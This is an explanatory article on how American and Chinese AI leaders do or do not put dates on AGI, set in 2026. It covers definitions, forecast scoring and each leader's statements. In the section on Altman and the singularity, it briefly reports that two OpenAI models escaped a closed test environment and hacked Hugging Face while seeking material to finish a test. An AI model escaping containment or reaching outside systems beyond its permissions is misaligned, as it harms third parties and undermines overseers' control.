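# How Chinese and American AI Leaders Date, or Decline to Date, the Arrival of AGI

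## What it means to put a date on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it, but their leaders differ in whether they say when it will arrive. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, of three American-owned laboratories, have given years, ranges or probabilities for AGI or something close to it. Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Yang Zhilin, of three prominent Chinese developers, mostly describe a direction, a sequence of stages or the amount of computing they intend to build. In the field, a timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. How much the difference between the two groups matters depends on what a timeline commits a person to, which is often less than it seems.

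### The six leaders

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI is still private, though it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that Altman gave safety and alignment work as his reason for waiting to list. OpenAI is now expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

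Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's listed parent company, Alphabet. He is British and works in London, so he counts as an American leader only in the sense that an American company owns his laboratory. In August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), he gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. At least one commentary has wrongly described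 this as a resignation from Google. Bonk's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that he was staying with the company, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, the company's drug-discovery business. He therefore made his earlier statements about AGI while running the laboratory, and has made any since August as a chairman who no longer manages it day to day.

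Liang founded the private company DeepSeek and kept control of it by leading its June funding round himself (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). DeepSeek may later list in Shanghai (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026).

Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese) is chief executive of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group that develops the Qwen models. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so Wu talks to public investors every quarter.

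Yang founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and owns about 51.8 percent of its domestic entity, according to Caixin Global. Moonshot is private too. *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* (Osawa) relayed a Chinese report that the company had applied to list in Hong Kong, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was considering Shanghai as well. Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, according to Caixin Global. He therefore has few public occasions to name a year for AGI.

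### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Alibaba abbreviates artificial superintelligence as ASI. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI" and defines it by a list of abilities.

Two further ideas come up in arguments about dates. One is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, which normally stay fixed once the company releases the model. The model can still read documents that users give it, and the software around it can save notes for later, but its built-in skill is the same in its hundredth week on a job as in its first. Liang names continual learning as the main missing piece. People who think AGI requires it, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it, will tend to give later dates than people who think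 saved notes are good enough.

The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Dates for superintelligence depend heavily on how long each round would take. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months. If every round instead takes twelve months, because experiments need chips and chips need factories, ten rounds take ten years. Two people who agree about today's systems and the month the cycle starts could therefore put its tenth round eight years apart.

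Definitions of AGI vary just as much. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis has long defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to propose a new scientific hypothesis rather than only test an existing one.

A system in 2030 that does better work than most accountants, programmers and lawyers but never has an original idea in physics might well count as AGI under the charter. It would not count under Hassabis's definition, because a single gap of that kind is enough to rule it out. But the charter's definition can also be the harder one to meet, if it is read literally. Much economically valuable work is physical, so a brilliant system without good robots could meet Hassabis's standard and still fall short of the charter's.

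Two people who both predict AGI in 2030 may still disagree, and two who predict it in 2028 and 2033 may expect the same machines in every year in between.

### The five parts of a prediction

A prediction that other people can check needs an event, definitions of its terms, a date or range, a probability, and a test that would show whether it came true. Most public statements about AGI lack at least two of these. An invented but typical example is "We could have AGI within a few years."

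- The event is unclear because of the word "have". A laboratory might have one such system running in private, customers might be able to buy it, or it might already be doing a large share of the world's work. Years could separate these. Let the event be that a company offers the system for sale.
- The definition is missing altogether. Let "AGI" mean a single AI system that does remote work at least as well as experienced professionals in 45 or more of 50 named occupations.
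- The date, "within a few years", has no end. A listener may hear three years, and the speaker can later say that he meant eight. Let it be 31 December 2030.
- The probability hides in "could", which fits a 5 percent chance as well as a 95 percent one. Let it be 60 percent.
- The test has to say who decides, and on what evidence. Let an outside panel collect 20 real assignments from each occupation, 1,000 in all, and give them both to the system and to professionals. Clients then grade the results without knowing who did the work. The system matches the professionals in an occupation if clients accept its work at least as often as theirs.

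Put together, the forecast reads: "There is a 60 percent chance that by 31 December 2030 a company will be selling an AI system that matches experienced professionals at remote work in at least 45 of these 50 occupations, as judged by clients who grade 20 assignments from each without knowing who did them." No chief executive is going to be this precise on stage, but in January 2031 anyone with the list and the grades could check whether the forecast had come true. Some people would still object that a system can pass this test without deserving the name AGI, and they might be right. The precise wording lets them object before the deadline, when the objection is still useful.

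One outcome cannot prove a 60 percent forecast wrong, because events with a 60 percent chance fail to happen 40 percent of the time. But one can score the forecast, ideally along with many others by the same person. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the system arrives on time and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 95 percent scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, so greater confidence improves the score if the system arrives on time and worsens it if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A claim that AGI "could" arrive by a given date cannot be scored, because it states no probability.

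Real statements from both countries meet few of the criteria on this list. In an August 2026 note to staff, which appears in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Hassabis wrote about AGI, "I feel it is close at hand". He has defined the term elsewhere, so the event is reasonably clear, but the note gives no year, probability or test.

Wu told a conference in September that machine thinking could be 1,000 times greater than human thinking in the future, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). The claim is less precise than the figure suggests, because there is no agreed unit for an amount of thinking and "in the future" sets no deadline.

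### Dated claims, staged claims and input targets

A dated claim ties a level of AI capability to a year, a range of years or a number of years from now. "AGI by 2030" may be a poor prediction if it comes with no definition or probability, but it is still a dated claim, and people can ask the speaker about it after 2030.

A staged claim gives the order of the steps towards AGI or superintelligence but no years. An invented example is "First AI will use tools on its own, then it will improve itself, and then it will surpass us." Wu's account of the path to superintelligence has this form. Such a claim can turn out false if the steps happen in a different order, for instance if AI surpasses people in nearly every field before it can improve itself, but a delay can't make it false.

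An input target is a dated promise about money, chips or electricity, and includes no forecast of what AI will be able to do. Wu gave several in Alibaba's earnings call of 19 November 2026, transcribed by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He expected mass production of a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, to begin in the first quarter of 2027, and large clusters of these chips to be in commercial use the following quarter. A successor, the J900, is due in 2028. He also kept to a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, with a profit margin above 20 percent. He gave no date for AGI or superintelligence in his prepared remarks.

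The V900 promise meets the five-part standard better than most predictions of AGI do, lacking only a probability. It specifies a chip, with three times the computing performance of the current one, and a quarter. Anyone following the company will know by April 2027 whether production has started.

A target for inputs such as chips implies a date for AGI only if one assumes something about how much ability a given amount of computing produces, and the listener usually supplies that assumption. The chips could arrive on schedule and the models trained on them could disappoint, or a better training method could make up for late chips. American companies set input targets as well. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The countries therefore differ in whether dated claims about AGI accompany such targets.

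### Medians, earliest dates and goals

Even a specific year can mean three different things, and press reports often confuse them. Suppose a forecaster with a consistent definition of AGI gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2032 and 80 percent by the end of 2045. The remaining 20 percent covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

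Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2032, which makes 2032 her median forecast. If an interviewer asks how soon AGI might come, she can honestly answer "as early as 2027". A headline saying that she "predicts AGI by 2027" would be wrong, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't arrive by then. Ranges can also be misread. "Five to ten years" may cover nearly everything the speaker considers possible or only the most likely years, and speakers seldom say which.

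If 2027 ends without AGI, she has not made a mistake, since she gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. But of the 90 percentage points that remain, 40 fall between 2028 and 2032, so her chance of AGI by the end of 2032 drops from 50 percent to 40/90, or about 44 percent. Her median moves past 2032, even though she has learned only that 2027 passed without AGI. Outsiders will see her push back her date, but without her original probabilities they can't tell whether her forecast was bad or the change is just arithmetic.

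A company goal is a date that an organisation works towards, and managers may choose it because it is demanding rather than because they expect to meet it. Google had a June 2026 launch target for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and in early August the model was months behind schedule, as Nolan reported. The delay is evidence about Google's planning, not about anyone's judgement of when AGI will arrive, and the same would be true if the goal had been AGI itself.

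The speaker's wording is usually the best guide to what a date means, though not a perfect one. "We expect" suggests a forecast, "could" or "as early as" the near end of a range, and "we aim" a goal. But when Wu said that Alibaba expects to start making the V900 in early 2027, he was partly stating a plan, because Alibaba designs the chip and decides how much to spend on it.

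## The dates given by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis usually answer when an interviewer asks how long AGI will take, but their dates refer to different things. Altman has given dates for both AGI and superintelligence, and has twice said how close the world is to a "singularity". Amodei's dates are for AI that has the abilities on a list he wrote. Hassabis's are for AGI, which he defines so strictly that almost no individual person would meet the definition.

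### Altman

Altman's best-known date is for superintelligence. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", he wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay posted on 23 September 2024. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and four thousand is September 2035. He gave no probability beyond "possible" and no test for superintelligence. OpenAI had already written in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, or by 2033, so the essay restated an existing company estimate in days, which sounds more striking, but did not make it earlier.

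Some journalists kept the hedge, as Morris did in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024), but others dropped it. In November 2024 Altman told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI. When Tan asked what he was excited about in 2025, Altman began his answer with AGI. Tom's Guide turned that answer into a firm prediction in *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025*.

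In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not say in that passage when AGI would arrive. The only year he mentioned there was 2025, when he thought AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce". Two weeks later, rumours were spreading that OpenAI already had AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that fans had read teasers from the company's employees as a sign of it. Altman replied on X that OpenAI was "not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", according to MSPoweruser's *No, OpenAI's AGI is not launching soon, "nor have we built it"*.

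Altman's definition of AGI has loosened. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Three Observations*, a post of February 2025, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and offered "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". An AI that only matched ordinary accountants, translators and programmers would meet this definition but not the charter's. In a footnote, he added that he did not mean to alter the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He had a practical reason to add this, because achieving AGI would end the agreement and force Microsoft to sign a new one, as Tom's Guide had pointed out.

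OpenAI also has a scale of five levels, from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Like the staged claims that the Chinese leaders favour, the scale puts the steps in order but gives no years. In January 2025 Altman said of the levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", as reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. The threshold in that title was a score of 85 percent on ARC-AGI, a test that rewards reasoning over recall of training data, and the new model had scored 87.5 percent. Later in 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

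Altman has given reasons for expecting steady progress, but they don't imply a date by themselves. In *Three Observations* he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means that if multiplying resources by ten adds one step of intelligence, two steps take a hundred times the resources and three take a thousand. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which makes the later steps more affordable. Neither observation gives the number of steps between today's models and AGI. If effective resources grew tenfold a year, one step would take a year and eight steps would take eight, so two people who accepted both observations in 2025 could expect AGI in 2026 and 2033 respectively.

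In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman dated developments narrower than AGI. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. That September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things people cannot do. Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence, but a model can do things people cannot without surpassing human intelligence in general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already been doing so for years.

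Altman returned to superintelligence in December 2025 in *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post for OpenAI. "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence," he wrote. That puts the deadline at December 2035, three months past the 4,000th day after his 2024 essay. In about fifteen months, he had hardly moved the outer limit of his forecast, but his wording had gone from "possible" to "almost certain".

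Altman's statements about AGI changed faster in 2026. In July, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, as 龙玥 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August, he gave his most specific date on record. Heath (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a long *TIME* article, that Altman thought OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. This forecast is separate from OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern and from the declaration about AGI by its president, Greg Brockman.

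The *TIME* date has a clear deadline, 31 December 2026, but Altman can decide whether OpenAI has met it, because the standard is what he would call AGI and nobody outside the company needs to see the system. In the same article Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that OpenAI was "80% of the way" to AGI. The company was then about ten years and eight months old. If its progress had been constant, the remaining 20 percent would take more than two and a half years, and it would reach AGI in 2029. Chen's figure fits Altman's date only if progress is now several times faster than its average since 2015, which both men may well believe, or if Chen didn't mean the percentage as a measurement.

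#### In the singularity, or on the eve of it

In 2026 Altman made inconsistent statements about whether the singularity had arrived. In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, he said, "We’re now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while looking for material to complete the test. In an interview released on 6 December by the podcast *The a16z Show*, he said that the San Francisco crowd was right "that we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026).

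Part of the trouble is that "singularity" has several definitions. ABC News explained it as the point at which AI can improve itself, and Stanciuc as the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term in 2005, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. In the July interview, Altman described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. On such a curve, a speaker can say we are "in" the singularity one month and "on the eve" of it another without having changed his mind.

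The purpose of the December conversation is a better explanation. Altman was arguing that AI companies need common limits on how fast and how far AI improves itself, and he said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Such limits make sense only if that process is not yet complete. The December wording is also consistent with *The Gentle Singularity*, where he had written that "we are past the event horizon". The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in. Someone who had crossed the horizon in 2025 could still be approaching the singularity in December 2026, so it is the July remark that does not fit with the other two.

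It also had the weakest support at the time. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face incident did not show a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, had set no goals of their own, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down. This objection is fair if a singularity is defined to require independence. It does not count against Altman's gradual version, but hardly any single event could, which makes his version hard to use as a forecast.

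### Amodei

Amodei's first widely quoted date comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI might do. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and added that it might also take much longer. The essay defines powerful AI more fully than Altman has ever defined AGI:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
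- It can use the tools of a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, a keyboard and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

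Under the last item, a laboratory that had a single system of Nobel quality, but too few chips to run it widely, would not yet have what Amodei was predicting. He argued that running a copy takes millions of times less computing power than training the model, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a huge number of copies. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people. But the definition covers only "most relevant fields", so powerful AI could have gaps that would disqualify it under Hassabis's definition of AGI.

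Amodei's phrase "as early as 2026" gives the start of a range but no end, which reporters often missed. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quoted the phrase accurately but applied it to AGI, a term Amodei avoids, while Tom's Guide reported that he predicted AGI "by 2026/2027". The Tom's Guide version was closer to his view by January 2025, when he wrote in a new essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In about three months, he had moved from giving 2026 as the earliest plausible year to giving 2026 or 2027 as the most likely. In another statement that month, he said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, which extends the range to early 2028. Anthropic made a similar forecast to the White House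 in 2025.

In the essay on DeepSeek, Amodei also expected that such a system would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. The forecast about ability therefore depends partly on an assumption about inputs, which outsiders can track. If the chips had not arrived, the date would have become much less likely by Amodei's own reasoning.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made forecasts about particular kinds of work. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported him as saying that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year (by January 2027) and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two years (by January 2028), and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years (by January 2031). These forecasts are easier to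 check than his forecast of "powerful AI", which is why people quote them alongside his earlier one about the share of code that AI would write.

Amodei's forecast about Nobel-level research is the closest to his definition of powerful AI. Its deadline falls within weeks of the end of 2027, the upper end of the range he had given a year earlier, so he had hardly changed his date.

Later in January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI, in which he wrote that he suspected it would arrive "in much less than 5 years". That would put its arrival well before the start of 2031. He also explained in passing that such a system would be technologically capable of most or all jobs, not only entry-level ones. The wording is looser than in January 2025, since "I suspect" is weaker than "most likely" and five years is longer than two, but the two forecasts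 don't contradict each other.

In the same essay, Amodei distinguished what AI can do from what employers have got it to do, and thought that the ability might take another one to five years to spread through white-collar work. This distinction affects how the Davos forecasts can be checked. A model could be capable of all of a programmer's work in January 2027 while most programmers still had their jobs, because companies need time to reorganise and customers need time to trust the results. Counting employed programmers in early 2027 would therefore not show whether a model could do their work.

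By the middle of 2026 Amodei was talking less about when powerful AI would arrive and more about how to respond to it. In a June interview with ABC News he proposed giving the American government a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe AI. On 12 September he went further, saying, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, but gave no new date for powerful AI.

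He did not need to withdraw his old forecast, since he said "progress will still seem fast". But by asking for a slowdown, he implied that people can choose the speed. His earlier dates had assumed that the industry would carry on as it was. Since September, his forecast has depended on whether the slowdown happens, and he has not said publicly what he expects in either case.

### Hassabis

When Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he regarded AGI as a 20-year mission, which points to 2030. His business plan for investors had two steps, to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford in 2026, he said that "by solve intelligence, we meant build AGI" (McDowell, 2026). He also remembered wondering whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early, when an early DeepMind system spent months learning the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen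 without winning a point.

His later statements are easier to compare once one turns them into calendar years.

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Calendar years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | A 20-year mission | 2030 |
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
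| January 2026 | 50 percent within the decade | By 2030, on the usual reading |
| January 2026 | "Five to 10 years" | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis gave the 2023 answer at a *Wall Street Journal* conference, and Bove's *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023) reports it. He also said there that very capable, very general systems would come in the next few years, so he may have expected a useful general system soon and AGI somewhat later.

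He appears to have pushed his estimate back in early 2025, when his range moved from 2028–2030 to 2030–2035 within about two months. He may have become more cautious, or he may have been speaking more loosely on one occasion than on the other. The March version is also vaguer, because it has AGI-like abilities only starting to emerge over the period rather than AGI arriving. The 2026 statements can look like either a delay or an acceleration, depending on which of the two earlier estimates is quoted.

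At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reported, Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance that AGI might come within the decade, in a joint appearance with Amodei. In a later talk the same week, he put the timeline at "five to 10 years". If "within the decade" means by the end of 2030, he placed half of his probability before 2031, when the five-to-ten-year range starts. The two statements are then consistent only if the range described the later half, or if "five" was his median and "ten" a pessimistic case. If he meant within the next ten years, they conflict in the other direction, because a range ending in 2036 would normally contain more than half of the probability. The simplest conclusion is that his median was in the early 2030s or slightly before, and that he had not worked it out to the year.

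Hassabis was much more definite in May. At the end of Google's annual developer conference, he said that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Later that week, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him what he had meant. Hassabis answered that AGI was only a few years away, perhaps in 2030, plus or minus a year. (The automated transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which readers could mistake for 20 or 30 years.) He used "the singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of AGI, so "the foothills" refers to roughly the same stage as Altman's "eve".

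He said he was speaking up because AI agents that can use software tools had started to be useful in people's work that year, and several things he had expected to take longer were coming together at once. In the same conversation he criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain" in what they say. Yet his own range of plus or minus one year, only slightly softened by a "maybe", is narrow for something about four years away, and much narrower than Altman's "few thousand days" for superintelligence.

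In October 2026, by then chairman and no longer chief executive, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. Even the later date, late 2029, is earlier than the middle of the range he had given in May, and seven years earlier than the far end of "five to 10 years". There is no sign that he loosened his definition between January and October. He seems to have changed his mind about how fast the work is going, which is more informative than a change of definition.

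#### The Einstein test

At Davos, Hassabis defined AGI strictly, as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January he thought current systems were "nowhere near" this. He said they could not yet learn from a few examples or learn continually, and needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. AI had started to prove mathematicians' conjectures, but he thought coming up with an important new one was much harder.

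He has proposed testing that last ability by training an AI system only on what people had written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

General relativity explains gravity as the bending of space and time by matter. Much of the raw material for it existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew of a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit each century that Newton's theory could not explain. But no book or paper contained the theory, so a system trained on those texts would have to connect these ideas, treat gravity as geometry, and find the equations without being asked for them.

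This is a much better test of originality than most, because it has a definite outcome and physicists could recognise a correct answer at once. It also separates posing a problem from solving one, which is the distinction Hassabis cares about. A system that settled every famous open question in mathematics would show extraordinary ability, but he could still reasonably ask whether it would have thought of the questions.

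The test would be hard to run, though. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from, so a model might fail because it had too little text, not because it couldn't come up with new ideas. Researchers would have to remove every later preface, footnote and catalogue entry from the old books, since one stray mention of curved spacetime could spoil the result. They would also have to avoid giving hints in their instructions, which is difficult when they already know the answer. A 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier, because Einstein published a paper that year on how gravity bends light. An earlier cutoff would make success more impressive but leave even less text to train on.

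It is debatable whether this standard should be called "human-level", since only Einstein passed the original test, and he had help from friends who knew more mathematics. Hassabis implicitly answers this objection by defining AGI as a system that can do whatever the human mind has been shown to do, which means comparing it with the best that people have achieved rather than with the average person. That standard is coherent, and it makes his date later than it would be under Altman's definition, even if the two men agreed about every model and benchmark. Passing the test would not be sufficient either, since a system could rediscover general relativity and still be unable to remember what it had learned a month earlier.

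### A target, an early bound and a probability

Altman's 2026, Amodei's 2026 and Hassabis's 2030 are different kinds of claim, though a news story can easily list them side by side. Altman's date is close to a target, because OpenAI decides what to train and he decides what to call it. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is an early bound, and leaves open how likely any later year is. Hassabis gave a probability of 50 percent at Davos, which makes arrival after 2030 as likely as arrival by then.

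The forecasts can also fail in different ways. Altman will have missed his date if OpenAI has no internal system that he would call AGI on 1 January 2027, although only people at OpenAI could show this. Nothing that happens in 2026 can refute Amodei's early bound, because he allowed for a much later arrival, but his January 2025 range will have failed if 2027 ends without powerful AI. No single outcome can refute Hassabis's 50 percent estimate, but his later, narrower forecasts are easier to criticize.

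One person could hold all three views, so the gap between 2026 and 2030 is poor evidence of a disagreement. But Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks at Davos show that they disagree about how far existing methods will go. Amodei expected Nobel-level research in several fields by January 2028, from models that Hassabis described that same week as nowhere near AGI. Such research would presumably include proposing important new ideas, which Hassabis considers the hardest part, so differences in definition can't explain the disagreement.

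At the same meeting, Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would never reach human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Kahn grouped Hassabis with LeCun, but Hassabis thought AGI needed a breakthrough or two, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach. In a survey by an American association of AI researchers that Barfield cited in March 2025, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that academics and companies differ partly because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at companies that spend heavily on them. This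 selection would make company leaders' dates earlier even if every leader were sincere, but it is not evidence of whether the optimists or the academics are right.

By the autumn of 2026 all three dates also depended on whether the AI companies would slow down, which was still undecided. Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, and told Shontell that he would stand up to his investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop. Hassabis had said at Stanford that he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have arrived about ten years later. If competition between companies can bring AGI forward by ten years, an agreement between them to slow down could make a forecast of two to three years far less accurate.

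## What Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Yang Zhilin say instead of a date

Liang, Wu and Yang have all said that AI is heading towards AGI, and in 2024 Liang and Yang each gave a number of years for it. Since then, Liang has said that nobody has found the missing method, Wu has described the stages on the way, and Yang has questioned whether there will be a moment of arrival. All three speak mainly in Chinese, and a poor English translation can make a claim sound firmer or vaguer than it was.

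### Liang

In July 2024, a journalist from Waves, part of the Chinese business news group 36Kr, asked Liang how long AGI would take. "It could be two, five, or ten years," he replied, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, adding that it would in any case happen in our lifetimes. Counted from the interview, that would be July 2026, 2029 or 2034.

The original Chinese (可能是 2 年、5 年或者 10 年) has the same three numbers, and the word 可能, "may", applies to all of them. Liang states only "in our lifetimes" without a hedge, and for a founder born in the 1980s that could mean any time until the 2060s or so. If he had thought AGI was most likely five years away, he would probably have said five.

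The journalist also asked for the main points of his roadmap to AGI. Liang said even people inside DeepSeek did not agree on one, but the company had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, the ability to work with images and sound as well as text. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise on both and might reach a high level by teaching itself. But he thought AGI might also require learning from the human world, where answers are much harder to check. His wide range fits this view, because practice on proofs and code might be enough within a few years, while learning from the world could take far longer.

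Two years later, Liang gave investors no number of years for AGI, according to a transcript that began to circulate on the Chinese internet in late July 2026. The transcript is of a four-hour online meeting connected with DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Momentum Works (2026), which writes about Asia's digital economy, translated selected questions and answers and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of the same meeting and reports that Liang was so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round. If that is right, much of the content is probably genuine, though he could also have been angry about a distorted version. Either way, individual sentences in the transcript are less reliable than its overall message.

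Two investors asked Liang when continual learning would arrive, and he gave neither a date. He told one that few people were working on it and that learning was "a problem", which might need many technologies rather than one. The other asked directly when he thought it could be solved, and Liang replied that DeepSeek had many promising ideas, but none worked yet, and that nobody else in the world had found a method either.

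Liang said DeepSeek wanted to solve continual learning first because an AI that keeps learning would speed up the company's own research, and after that "general intelligence becomes easy". He considered building it by hand, from ever more labelled examples, tiring and poor value for the effort. Continual learning is different from recursive self-improvement, though the investor who raised the subject treated them as the same. A model could keep learning in an accounts department without ever doing AI research. Liang's plan connects the two, because he wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek's own researchers before anyone else, so that they can build the next one faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI but did not say how long it would take.

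Another investor asked how DeepSeek divided its resources between an unsolved problem like this one and more predictable work, such as catching up on coding agents. Liang said there was almost nothing to divide, because exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He described it as "having a lucky dip" that anyone can reach into, and he could not say what decides what each person pulls out.

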